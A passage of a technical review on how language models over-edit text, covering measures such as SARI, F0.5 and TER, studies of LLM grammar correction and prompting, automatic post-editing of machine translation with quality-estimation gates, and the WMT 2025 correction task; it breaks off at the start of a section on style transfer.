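- Keep precision = what both the output and the reference kept / what the output kept
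- Keep recall = what both kept / what the reference kept

The full measure does this for single words and short runs of words. The table uses single words only. It compares the learner's sentence *My brother have many friend at school* with the reference *My brother has many friends at school*.

| Output | Keep precision | Keep recall | F1 for keeping | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My brother has many friends at school.* | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
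| *My brother has made numerous friends at his school.* | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Unchanged copy | 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

Keep recall measures preservation. It falls when the system replaces *many*, while keep precision falls when the system leaves *have* and *friend* in place. The F1 for keeping combines the two, so over-editing and under-editing can produce similar scores. Researchers interested in over-editing should therefore report keep recall separately. Inserting *his* doesn't change which single words are kept, but it splits the two-word run *at school*, so it does affect the full measure.

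The keep part of the score needs a reference only to show which of the original words should stay. In *I often look at TV*, replacing *look at* with *see* gets the same keep score as replacing it with *watch*. But if the reference rewrites more than necessary, a system that preserves more of the original than the reference does will lose keep precision.

### When the measures disagree

Outside grammar correction, a request may allow very different results. Zhang and colleagues describe an instruction to update an article about Isidore Mankofsky. A model correctly added information about his death, but the reference text instead contained an updated account of his works, so the edit would score very low. They address this by writing more specific instructions, which narrow the range of valid answers and make unrequested changes easier to identify.

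Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues compared common measures in *EditEval*, a benchmark with seven kinds of editing task, including fixing grammar, simplifying and updating. They calculated how closely the measures' scores for several models correlated, leaving out the updating tasks and one family of models. BLEU, which counts the runs of words that an output shares with the reference, and ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, each correlated almost perfectly with a variant of itself. But the correlations between the BLEU measures and the ROUGE measures were slightly negative, from −0.29 to −0.10. SARI had a correlation of 0.83 with a measure that compares the edits themselves.

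In one of the benchmark's sets of sentences that needed grammar or spelling fixes, an unchanged copy of the input scored 86.0 on GLEU, higher than any model tested, even though it left every error in place. On SARI, the copy scored 32.3 and the best model 52.1.

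## How much language models overcorrect grammar

When users simply ask language models to fix errors, the models make many edits that match no reference correction, and newer models do not reliably make fewer. Better instructions prevent many of these edits, but the models then often miss more errors.

For every 100 corrections in the reference, a system with precision P and recall R makes 100 × R × (1 − P) / P edits that match none of them. At 50% precision and 60% recall, for example, it makes 60 matching edits and 60 unmatched ones. Only some of the unmatched edits are overcorrections.

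### The first tests of chat models

In 2023, Fang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct sentences while changing their structure as little as possible. On the BEA-2019 test, it had a recall of 69.0% and a precision of 30.5%, so it made 157 edits that matched no reference correction for every 100 reference corrections. T5, a specialised system with almost the same recall, made 24 such edits.

Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, tried ten wordings of the request. On the fluency corpus *JFLEG*, GPT-4 scored 24.5 out of 100 on GLEU when asked to make the text more fluent, and 60.1 when asked to fix grammar and spelling and copy any correct sentence unchanged. Some of the looser wordings also produced stray text. One response continued the learner's sentence with *when the traffic is more light* before giving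 the correction.

Even with the best prompt wording, the models sometimes added content. One learner compared driving one's own car with *travelling by car*, and GPT-4 changed the second phrase to *traveling by public transportation*. The learner probably meant that, but the text doesn't mention public transport. Crowd workers rated GPT-4's version 9 out of 10 and the human correction, which kept *by car*, 4 out of 10. Another learner wrote *If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately.* GPT-3.5 completed the sentence with *cancelled* and GPT-4 with *shown*, so at least one completion was not what the learner meant.

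Davis and colleagues tested whether stricter prompts would help. They asked ten models to make minimal changes, and in one prompt they told the model to change as few words as possible and not to rephrase anything that was already grammatical. On essays by intermediate learners, GPT-4 with its best prompt had a precision of 47.3% and a recall of 47.7%, which amounts to 53 unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections. Flan-T5, a much smaller model from Google, made only 13, but its recall was 21.3%, less than half of GPT-4's. Its F0.5 was still nearly as high (44.7 against 47.4).

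### Asking for minimal edits

Karpo and Chernodub tested seven more recent models. Six are commercial: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The seventh, Qwen3-8B, is a small model with downloadable weights.

The researchers wrote five prompts by hand. The plain prompt instructs the model to fix all grammar and spelling errors and to copy the sentence if there are none. The minimal-edit prompt includes the instruction "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase." and rules against changing the style. The other three add ERRANT's 25 error categories, eight example corrections, or both to the minimal-edit prompt.

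The table shows precision, recall and F0.5, in that order, for three of the models on 4,384 practice sentences from BEA-2019. Each request contained one sentence.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.6 / 51.1 / 56.2 | 49.6 / 53.8 / 50.4 | 45.3 / 46.9 / 45.6 |
| Minimal-edit | 70.2 / 30.7 / 55.8 | 65.6 / 31.9 / 54.2 | 56.4 / 27.6 / 46.7 |
| Minimal-edit, categories | 67.9 / 33.9 / 56.6 | 63.1 / 34.0 / 53.9 | 52.6 / 27.5 / 44.5 |
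| Minimal-edit, examples | 66.1 / 40.6 / 58.8 | 63.1 / 37.4 / 55.5 | 58.1 / 30.1 / 49.0 |
| Minimal-edit, both | 66.5 / 41.3 / 59.3 | 62.7 / 36.5 / 54.8 | 57.8 / 29.7 / 48.6 |

The minimal-edit instruction lowered recall by 6 to 22 points across the seven models. F0.5 still rose by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of them because it weights precision more heavily than recall. It fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.6.

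For every 100 reference corrections, the instruction cut Opus's unmatched edits from 38 to 13 and its matching edits from 51 to 31. It was only partly selective, since it removed about two thirds of the unmatched edits but also two fifths of the matching ones. Measured by F1, Opus would have dropped from 54 to 43. The eight examples helped more, restoring half of the lost recall while lowering precision by only four points.

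Adding the list of error categories to the prompt, with examples, raised F0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowered it for the other five models. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the strongest models use the list as a limit on what to change, while for the others it is noise.

The list also limits edits only loosely, because almost any edit fits one of ERRANT's categories. Replacing *many* with *numerous* could pass as correcting a wrong adjective, and one category covers complex errors that require some paraphrasing.

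### Many sentences in one request

Karpo and Chernodub also varied how many sentences they sent at once, from 1 to 120. The sentences were numbered and unrelated, and the prompt included both the examples and the categories. All seven models left more sentences unchanged in the largest batches than when they received one sentence at a time.

| Model | Sentences left untouched, 1 → 120 per request | Precision | Recall |
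|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% → 47.0% | 57.6 → 65.7 | 48.4 → 38.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% → 51.3% | 66.5 → 69.0 | 41.3 → 38.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% → 50.5% | 59.0 → 64.9 | 52.5 → 37.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.7% → 49.2% | 55.1 → 63.8 | 44.2 → 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.6% → 48.0% | 62.7 → 64.4 | 36.5 → 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.2% → 34.8% | 54.7 → 53.4 | 53.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% → 80.7% | 55.1 → 65.9 | 32.8 → 11.4 |

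Batching, which the researchers call a targeted way to reduce overcorrection, is more targeted for some models than for others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, going from 1 to 120 sentences per batch removed about 16 unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections, but also about 15 correct ones. In batches of 60, GPT-4.1-mini made about 13 fewer unmatched edits and lost only 4 or 5 correct ones. Qwen3-8B largely stopped correcting.

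Two models don't fit the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left slightly more sentences alone but edited others more heavily, and the share of sentences in which it changed six or more words rose from 2.7% to 4.2%.

The three large commercial models had their best F0.5 with batches of 15 sentences, but this was only about one or two points higher than with single sentences. Batching also left more awkward wording in place, according to an automatic fluency score that fell as the batches grew.

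Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that attention dilution leads language models to make fewer stylistic changes in longer inputs, while still correcting obvious errors. When a model generates a token, it assigns weights to the preceding tokens. These weights add up to 1, so each token in a longer input receives a smaller share on average.

They did not test this explanation and say confirming it would take controlled experiments on open-weight models. The explanation would also have to account for Gemini 3 Flash, which barely responded. Other mechanisms are possible. For example, a model that has just copied several sentences unchanged may be more likely to copy the next one.

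### How far prompting can go

Finally, Karpo and Chernodub used Claude Opus 4.6 to tune the fullest prompt. Claude examined a model's mistakes on the practice sentences, proposed one change to the prompt at a time, and kept it only if F0.5 rose. The researchers guided the process and assessed about 100 candidate prompts per model. To save money, they tuned prompts only for Qwen3-8B and the three smaller commercial models, and gave each large model the prompt tuned for its smaller relative.

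The Gemini prompt replaces ERRANT's categories with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, and includes the warning "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake." It bans synonym swaps and allows only a few kinds of punctuation fixes.

With this prompt and 15 sentences per request, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on the BEA-2019 test. The best single model trained specifically for the task, by Staruch and colleagues, scored 78.70. Karpo and Chernodub ran each test only once, so the 0.38-point gap may well be due to chance. Gemini's precision rose from 53.3% with the plain prompt to 82.3% with the tuned one. By the formula above, its unmatched edits fell from about 65 to about 14 per 100 reference corrections.

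These scores are much higher than those on the practice sentences, partly because the test has five sets of corrections for each sentence and the practice data has one. With the same prompt and batch size, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 69.8% on the practice sentences and 78.6% on the test. Some of its apparent overcorrections on the practice sentences were probably acceptable edits missing from the single set of corrections.

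On CoNLL-2014, the F0.5 scores were:

| Model | Plain prompt, one sentence | Full prompt, batched | Tuned prompt, batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.0 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 59.8 |

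With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the far smaller Qwen3-8B and lower than the 53.2 that ChatGPT reached in 2023 with three examples in its prompt. Only the two Claude models beat ChatGPT's score, so newer models were not reliably better at handling a plain request on this test. Most models scored much higher with the full prompt, but it combines the minimal-edit rules, examples, categories and batching, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

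Tuning helped less reliably on CoNLL-2014 than on BEA-2019, and three models did slightly worse with the tuned prompt. The best tuned system, which used Gemini, scored 67.08. Karpo and Chernodub report that Türker and Eryiğit (2026), in *Instruction-following LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, had already reached 67.05 with a much simpler method, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a minimal-edit instruction and no examples. On BEA-2019, however, the same method scored only 64.91, more than 13 points behind.

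A likely reason is that the tuned prompts partly reflect what BEA-2019's annotators count as an error. The researchers chose the prompts using practice sentences from the same competition, and several of the new rules cover its punctuation conventions. Under one of them, the model splits *I was tired, I went home* into two sentences. Such rules help a system match one group of annotators, but another editor might keep the comma.

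A prompt tuned for one model can also make another correct far fewer errors. Qwen3-8B's recall in batches of 15 fell from 24.8% with the untuned prompt to 6.8% with the prompt tuned for Gemini. Anyone who copies a published prompt should therefore check how many errors their own model still corrects.

### What the extra edits do to a text

Precision, the share of a model's edits that match the reference corrections, varies widely by type of edit. Fang and colleagues measured it for ChatGPT on 350 whole essays from BEA-2019. ChatGPT's precision was 82% for spelling and 65% for subject-verb agreement, but 41% for word order, 19% for adverbs and 13% for conjunctions such as *and* or *but*. A specialised system had a precision of 46% on conjunctions.

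Reordering often comes with real repairs. One learner in the study by Coyne and colleagues wrote *a trip that I have recently been to and the place is Agra*. GPT-4 changed this to *a recent trip I took to Agra*, and three crowd workers each rated the correction 10 out of 10. The original needed correcting, since people don't go *to* a trip. But GPT-4 also moved *recently*, turned it into an adjective and merged two clauses, so the learner can't easily see which part was wrong.

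Synonym swaps are easier to see across whole essays. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) used 656 English essays by college students from ten parts of Asia. Professional proofreaders had already edited the essays, and the researchers had GPT-4o and two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1) proofread the unedited originals.

On average, the proofreaders increased the number of different words in an essay by less than one, while GPT-4o increased it by about 20 and the other two models by about 17 each. None of the models lengthened the essays by more than about six words, so they were mostly replacing the students' words, often with rarer and less concrete ones. The proofreaders had no significant effect on how rare or concrete the words were. The models also put more adjectives before nouns and used more clauses.

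When proofreading student essays, both people and models made neighbouring words fit together better, as measured by how strongly word pairs are associated in ordinary English. The models raised this score nearly twice as much as people did. The gap between weaker and stronger students also became harder to see, so a teacher would find it harder to judge from the proofread essays how well each student writes.

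The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Both groups had instructions to edit errors and inappropriate wording until the essays were fully intelligible, but only the proofreaders had instructions not to rewrite, add content or reorganise. Human proofreaders also vary widely in how much they change. Sung and colleagues cite a study in which 14 of them made between 113 and 472 changes to the same essay.

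### Other languages

Early results in other languages resembled those in English. In Fang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT made 38 unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections in German, compared with 18 for a specialised system. In Chinese it made 98, compared with 36. It also had higher recall in both languages.

Incomplete references affect these comparisons too. Rozovskaya and Roth (2026), in *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, found that GPT-4, when scored by a closest-reference method, outperformed traditional systems in almost all the languages they tested.

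Some extra edits change the meaning of the text. *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Grammatical Error Correction for Brazilian Portuguese* (2023) reports a manual check of each correction. GPT-3.5 made 41 corrections that were grammatical but changed the meaning, and GPT-4 made 13. GPT-4 was not more thorough, however, as the two models missed errors about equally often (22 and 23 times).

The most detailed recent results outside English are for Ukrainian. In *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested eleven commercial models on 1,274 sentences. With a plain English prompt, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored slightly lower on F0.5 than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

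The newer models found more errors. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 66%, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1-mini, but it made 129 unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections, compared with 81. The researchers blame overcorrection and suggest that models built for reasoning overinterpret the task. They ran the GPT-5 models at only one level of reasoning effort, so their results don't show whether reasoning is the cause.

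The researchers then wrote a detailed minimal-edit prompt in Ukrainian. It lists 16 types of error, explains conventions such as when to use a dash in dialogue, and names changes to avoid, including replacing words with synonyms and changing the style of quotation marks. The table compares it with the plain English prompt. Neither prompt includes examples.

| Model | Precision, plain → detailed | Recall, plain → detailed | Unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections |
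|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.9 → 57.1 | 63.0 → 63.2 | 108 → 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 → 67.6 | 46.2 → 47.1 | 51 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8 → 62.4 | 45.8 → 48.6 | 64 → 29 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39.1 → 46.7 | 51.9 → 51.5 | 81 → 59 |

Three of the four models made fewer than half as many unmatched edits, and none lost more than half a point of recall. In English, the short minimal-edit instruction had lowered every model's recall by at least 6 points. Switching languages doesn't explain GPT-5.4's improvement, because translating the plain prompt into Ukrainian lowered its precision to 32.7%.

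The content of the detailed prompt is a more likely explanation. The plain prompt mentions only grammar and spelling, whereas the annotators also corrected punctuation, and the largest gains from detailed instructions came in punctuation and grammatical case. This suggests that many of the extra edits came from an unclear request. Once the prompt defined what counted as an error, the models could leave more of the text alone and still fix as many errors. However, the detailed instructions also led the model to stop correcting several rarer types of error.

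## Post-editing machine translation without making it worse

Automatic post-editing (APE) systems correct machine translations. Many have done worse than leaving the translation unchanged, which is a serious strategy in APE, although a grammar corrector that did the same would get an F0.5 of zero. Researchers train and test APE systems on triplets of a source text, its machine translation and a human translator's correction of that translation.

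Chatterjee (2019), in *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation*, explains why people correct translations instead of improving the system that produces them. A small translation agency often relies on a service such as Google's, which it cannot retrain. The service repeats its mistakes, so a second system can learn to fix them before a human editor sees the text. The second system can also adapt the wording to a client's terminology.

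### Comparing the result with the draft

The usual measure is translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn a system's output into the human version, per 100 words of the human version:

TER = 100 × (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the reference

A shift moves a run of words to another place and counts as one edit. Lower scores are better, and an output much longer than the reference can score above 100. Researchers calculate TER for both the APE system's output and the raw translation, known as the "do nothing" baseline. If the raw translation scores lower, the system has made the text worse by this measure.

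Like the reference-based scores for grammar correction, TER can penalize an edit that improves the translation. Chatterjee illustrates overcorrection with a German translation of *All values, even primitive values, are objects*. The TER figures below ignore punctuation and capital letters.

| Version | Text | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | *alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte.* | 40 |
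| APE output | *Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte.* | 80 |
| Human correction | *Bei allen Werten, auch Grundwerten, handelt es sich um Objekte.* | 0 |

The APE system doubled the TER, and Chatterjee counts its changes as new errors. But the machine translation was ungrammatical, because *handelt es sich um* needs *bei* and the dative case. The human editor supplied them, while the system replaced the phrase with *sind* ("are"). Both repairs take four edits and give correct German. The system's change looks more like a good edit that the reference doesn't contain than like overcorrection. TER is more reliable for segments (sentences or short passages) that the human editor left alone.

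### Why good drafts are hard to improve

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held shared tasks on automatic post-editing (APE) since 2015. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern. Neural APE systems improved the output of statistical translators but struggled once neural translators began producing the drafts. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in 2023 improved on the raw English–Marathi translations. APE systems built on large language models did improve neural translations in 2024, but APE systems struggled again in 2025, when most of the drafts also came from language models.

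The quality of the draft makes a large difference. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, trained conventional APE models on data from the shared tasks. Post-editing cut TER from 47.43 to 21.48 for English–Hindi, where the drafts were poor, but only from 19.06 to 18.91 for English–German, where they were much better. The pairs also differ in language and amount of training data, so draft quality may not explain the whole gap.

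Some simple arithmetic shows why good drafts are a problem. Editing improves a text on average only if

share needing repair × average gain > share already good × average harm

Suppose 20% of segments need repair and gain 10 points each from editing, while the other 80% are already good and lose an average of 3 points. The gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and the loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the text ends up 0.4 points worse. A system could cause that 3-point average loss by damaging three in ten of the good segments by 10 points each and leaving the other good segments unchanged.

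Now suppose the translator improves but the editor stays the same:

| Share needing repair | Net result (gain 10, harm 3) | Most harm the editor can do and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.5 | 10.0 |
| 20% | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| 5% | −2.35 | 0.5 |

An editor that improves poor drafts makes good ones worse, even if it edits the same way. In practice the problem is probably worse, because a better translator also leaves smaller errors, so each repair helps less.

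Wijesiri and colleagues partly tested this by training Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to post-edit translations from English into Sinhala. The trained model raised TER from 24.98 to 25.85 on literary texts translated by Google Translate, but lowered it from 59.19 to 56.89 on drafts from a weaker translator.

Two of their other results suggest that the amount of harm depends on more than the quality of the draft. The trained model did not make the news drafts worse, even though they were already excellent, with a TER of 7.93. Most of the corrections concerned punctuation and spelling, which suggests that an editor can avoid making very good drafts worse if its edits are predictable enough. On English–Marathi, where the drafts were about as good as the Sinhala literary ones, the same kind of model lowered TER from 22.93 to 22.24. The researchers suspect that inconsistent corrections in the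 literary training data led the model to make bad edits.

### Quality estimation as a gate

The break-even condition assumes that the editor works on every segment. If another system could pick out the segments that need repair, the editor could leave the good ones alone. This is one use of quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. Some quality estimators score a whole segment and others label individual words. Chatterjee distinguishes three ways to combine quality estimation with APE: deciding whether to edit at all, guiding the editor towards particular words, and choosing between the draft and the edited version.

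Suppose a gate in the example above sends 80% of the faulty segments to the editor but only 30% of the good ones. The gain falls to 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 and the loss to 0.8 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.72. The net result changes from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 0.88, even though the gate misses a fifth of the faulty segments.

Good gates are hard to build, at least for Sinhala. Wijesiri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label 200 literary translations as acceptable or in need of editing, and told it to choose editing only for genuine errors. It flagged 144 of the 146 translations that human editors had changed, but also 48 of the 54 they had left alone. A gate with those rates would still leave the example above with a loss of about 0.16.

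GPT-5.2 then edited the segments it had flagged, and TER rose from 28.82 to 36.75. Without the gate it rose to 37.51, although the model's instructions were to make as few changes as possible and not to alter style, word choice or word order where the meaning was right. Adding five examples, two of which showed text left unchanged, lowered TER to 34.93, still about 6 points worse than no editing. TER will have penalised some valid repairs, but that can't explain the 48 false alarms, a few of which may be errors that the human editors overlooked.

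Smaller specialised tools did little better. The researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual model, to recognise segments that needed editing. Given one that needed editing and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ready-made quality estimator scored 58%.

### Quality estimation as a constraint

Deoghare and colleagues used quality estimation to protect individual words while the APE model is writing. Their method works as follows:

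1. A quality estimator labels each word of the draft OK or BAD.
2. Each unbroken run of OK words becomes a required phrase.
3. The APE model generates its correction with grid beam search. Ordinary beam search extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable. The grid version also tracks how many required phrases each partial output contains, so that the finished text includes all of them.

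The model can rewrite whatever lies between the required phrases. The method needs a separate quality estimator for the language pair, unlike the edit voting that Goto and colleagues tried in grammar correction. The table shows TER for the same APE models with different decoding methods.

| | English–German | English–Marathi | English–Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw translation | 19.06 | 22.93 | 47.43 |
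| Ordinary beam search | 18.91 | 19.39 | 21.48 |
| Required phrases | 18.26 | 17.95 | 19.62 |
| Required phrases, perfect labels | 17.74 | 17.31 | 19.43 |
| Top-k sampling | 18.43 | 18.18 | 19.46 |

Requiring these phrases in the output lowered TER by 0.65 points for German, 1.44 for Marathi and 1.86 for Hindi compared with ordinary beam search. For German, this raised the improvement over the raw translation from 0.15 to 0.80 points. Perfect labels would have helped more. When the estimator wrongly labels a mistranslated word OK, the method forces the mistake into the output.

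The last row shows top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the k most probable ones and uses no quality estimates. It achieved most of the method's improvement for German and Marathi, and slightly more than the method did for Hindi. The researchers reported the best k for each language pair, which somewhat inflates its results. Even so, much of the method's gain may come from abandoning ordinary beam search, and protecting the OK words may have added only a few tenths of a point.

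### The 2025 error-correction task

In 2025, WMT asked participants to correct translations with as few changes as possible. Lavie and colleagues released 6,000 translations from English, 1,000 each into Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Each came with quality estimates in the form of a score and marks showing where the errors were.

The main score was ΔCOMET. COMET is a family of models trained on human ratings of translations, and the version used here compares a translation with its source and needs no reference:

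ΔCOMET = COMET of the edited translation − COMET of the draft

A draft left unchanged has a ΔCOMET of zero. A second measure, the gain-to-edit ratio, divides ΔCOMET by the TER between the edited translation and the draft, so the same improvement scores higher if it takes fewer edits. Three participants submitted six entries, and the organisers added two baselines.

| Entry | Method | Average ΔCOMET |
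|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI 1 | Choose among the draft and several fresh translations | +0.020 |
| Phrase 1 | Improve fluency, reasoning through the corrections | +0.003 |
| Baseline | Edit the draft using automatic error marks | 0.000 |
| Baseline | Translate afresh, ignoring the draft | 0.000 |
| Pacifico | Explain the errors, then correct them | −0.006 |
| Phrase 3 | Correct errors only | −0.006 |
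| Phrase 2 | Improve fluency | −0.010 |
| SurreyPAI 2 | Blank out the marked errors and fill the gaps | −0.011 |

Only two of the six entries improved the translations overall. Five of the six improved the Icelandic translations, but every entry except the winner made the Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations worse on average. Lavie and colleagues note that, as in earlier years, the gains are larger where the drafts are weaker. The Phrase entry that told its model to correct only errors still made the translations worse overall.

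### Whether choosing a new translation is editing

*Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes both SurreyPAI entries. In the winning entry, up to six open-weight language models translated each English text without seeing the draft. A COMET model then scored the new translations and the draft, and the system kept whichever scored highest. It kept the draft in 2,829 cases, nearly half of the total. TowerPlus-9B produced almost all of the replacements.

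The same COMET model chose the translations and scored the competition. Since the draft was always among the candidates, the entry could hardly score below zero on any segment, even if the translation got worse. Padmanabhan presents the method partly as a test of how high such a score can go, and acknowledges that no person checked whether the translations had improved.

One of Padmanabhan's examples suggests that they sometimes hadn't. The English text is a review of game controllers, and the replacement raised the COMET score of the Chinese translation from 0.7751 to 0.7797. The draft had translated *bumpers* as 肩键, the usual Chinese term for a controller's shoulder buttons, but the replacement used 缓冲器, which means a device that absorbs shocks. It also translated *face buttons* as buttons belonging to a person's face.

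COMET scores are also unreliable for detecting added content. Lavie and colleagues describe CoDrift, a test set of translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. Quality estimators, including the COMET family used in this task, often rate them highly. Kim and Kim (2026) found the same weakness in English–Korean post-editing (*Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*). In one case, post-editing turned the short heading *A final push for female equality* into two sentences about a World Bank strategy, with material from elsewhere in the document. Outputs of this kind still scored around 0.78.

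The winning entry either leaves a draft alone or replaces it completely, and good wording survives a replacement only by coincidence. This makes the method closer to translation with a quality check than to correction. Someone who just needs the best available translation has no reason to care whether it resembles the draft. But if a client has already approved the terminology, or a reviewer has checked half the document, a fresh translation discards that work. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for ordinary translation, where there is no draft to preserve. They generate a pool of candidates and have language models vote between pairs of them.

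In Icelandic, the winner gained 0.037 with a gain-to-edit ratio of 0.027. The Phrase entry that corrected only errors gained 0.027 with a ratio of 0.063, so it improved the translation more than twice as much per unit of editing. A reviewer who has to check every change might reasonably prefer it.

Padmanabhan's second entry was much closer to editing, and it came last. It replaced the marked errors with blanks and had TowerPlus-9B fill them in. It changed nothing if the draft's quality score was 0.90 or higher. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it left minor errors alone when there were more serious ones. These rules limited the number of edits but didn't ensure that the edits were good. In one Japanese story, the model put the English word *HEARTBREAK* in the middle of a sentence. Padmanabhan suggests that some of the drafts came from larger and more capable models than the one correcting them.

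### Detecting error-free segments in 2026

The three main evaluation tasks at WMT (2026) don't include error correction, but the organisers added a task on detecting error-free segments, which is the gate problem on its own. For each segment, a system must predict whether the translation could be published without further human work. The correct answer is yes if human annotators marked no errors in the segment and scored it at least 85 out of 100.

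WMT defines errors strictly, counting problems of style, register and local convention. A gate built to this standard would send more text to the editor than one that flagged only mistranslations, and a user who asked only for errors of meaning to be fixed might find that it flags too much. The organisers expect one class to be much larger than the other, so they score entries with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It takes account of true and false positives and negatives, so a system can't score well by giving the same answer every time.

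The task has commercial appeal because an inexpensive way to identify segments that need no editing can save both human and machine editing. *Pterodactyl* (Y., 2026) describes an entry designed to do this at very low cost. Systems entered in the task on locating errors are also entered in this one automatically. WMT counts a segment as error-free only if the system finds no errors in it, so one false alarm is enough to send a good segment for editing.

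### When models edit less than people

Models don't always over-edit translations. *LangMark* (2025) contains about 207,000 triplets, each made up of an English source text, a machine translation into one of seven languages, and a professional linguist's correction. The source texts came from a software company's marketing documents, and the translations came from a system tailored to the company. When eight language models edited the translations in a test portion of the data, all of them made fewer edits than the linguists.

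Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the linguists' number of edits, but both scored below the raw translation in all seven languages on chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a text shares with the reference. GPT-4o edited more selectively and beat the raw translation in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the segments that needed correction but also changed many that didn't. These are 2024 models, so the ranking is out of date, but the results show that a model can make fewer edits than a person and still make too many in the wrong places.

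The comparison with people is also uneven. The linguists had glossaries, style guides and lists of terms not to translate, whereas each model saw 20 similar source segments with their final translations. The linguists' instructions were to use "as much of the MT output as possible", but also to make the text read as if someone had written it in the target language. Some of the edits the models failed to make will have depended on the client's preferences. Others depended on context, as when the German draft translated a business *pitch* as the black, tar-like substance.

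Human judges can also like edits that don't improve automatic scores. Kim and Kim had three professional translators rank five Korean versions of 886 segments, with lower ranks being better. Post-edits by GPT-4o-mini had an average rank of 2.39, or 2.22 when the model was given the whole document, compared with 2.58 for human post-edits. Most of the models' edits were paraphrases. The models were prompted to produce a fluent and natural translation, so many of these paraphrases were within the request.

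In the Sinhala study, one model edited too little and another too much. In a sample of 200 literary segments that all needed an edit, Gemma 3 1B returned 71.5% unchanged, and only 4% of its outputs matched the human correction. NLLB-600M, a translation model that the researchers trained on the same data, edited much more indiscriminately and raised TER from 24.98 to 30.78. The researchers then added a penalty that made tokens less likely if they did not appear in the nearby part of the draft. As the penalty grew, Gemma's TER fell steadily until it matched that of the raw translation, but no setting lowered it further, so its edits did not improve the translation on average. Even a strong penalty lowered NLLB-600M's TER only to 29.59.

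Gemma both under-edited and over-edited the same texts. It copied 93.5% of its output tokens from the draft, and about 29% of all its output tokens were copied where the human editor had made a change. Of the few tokens it did change, more than four in five replaced wording that the editor had kept. The average probability it gave was nearly the same for needless changes (0.80) and correct ones (0.81), so its confidence did not help tell them apart.

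The human Sinhala editors were free to make stylistic changes, and GPT-5.2 labelled 49.5% of a sample of their literary edits as purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked part of the sample and agreed with one another fairly well. Some of the edits that Gemma missed were therefore optional. If a user had asked only for errors to be fixed, leaving those passages unchanged would have been right, even though TER counts it as a failure.

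## Changing the style while keeping the content

Someone who turns a text message into a formal letter may have to replace nearly every word. Researchers call this task text style transfer: changing an attribute of a text, such as its formality, while keeping its content. Paraphrasing also keeps the content, but the user asks for new wording without specifying a style. In both tasks, a faithful rewrite can change many words, so edit distance is a poor measure of over-editing. To find unrequested changes, we have to compare the claims in the original with those in the rewrite.

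### What a request for formality covers

Suppose an employee writes *hey, gonna be like 20 min late tmrw, trains are a mess again* and asks a model to make it formal. The model returns *Hello, I will be 20 minutes late tomorrow because of a signal failure. I will make up the time.*

| Original | Rewrite | Does the request cover it? |
|---|---|---|
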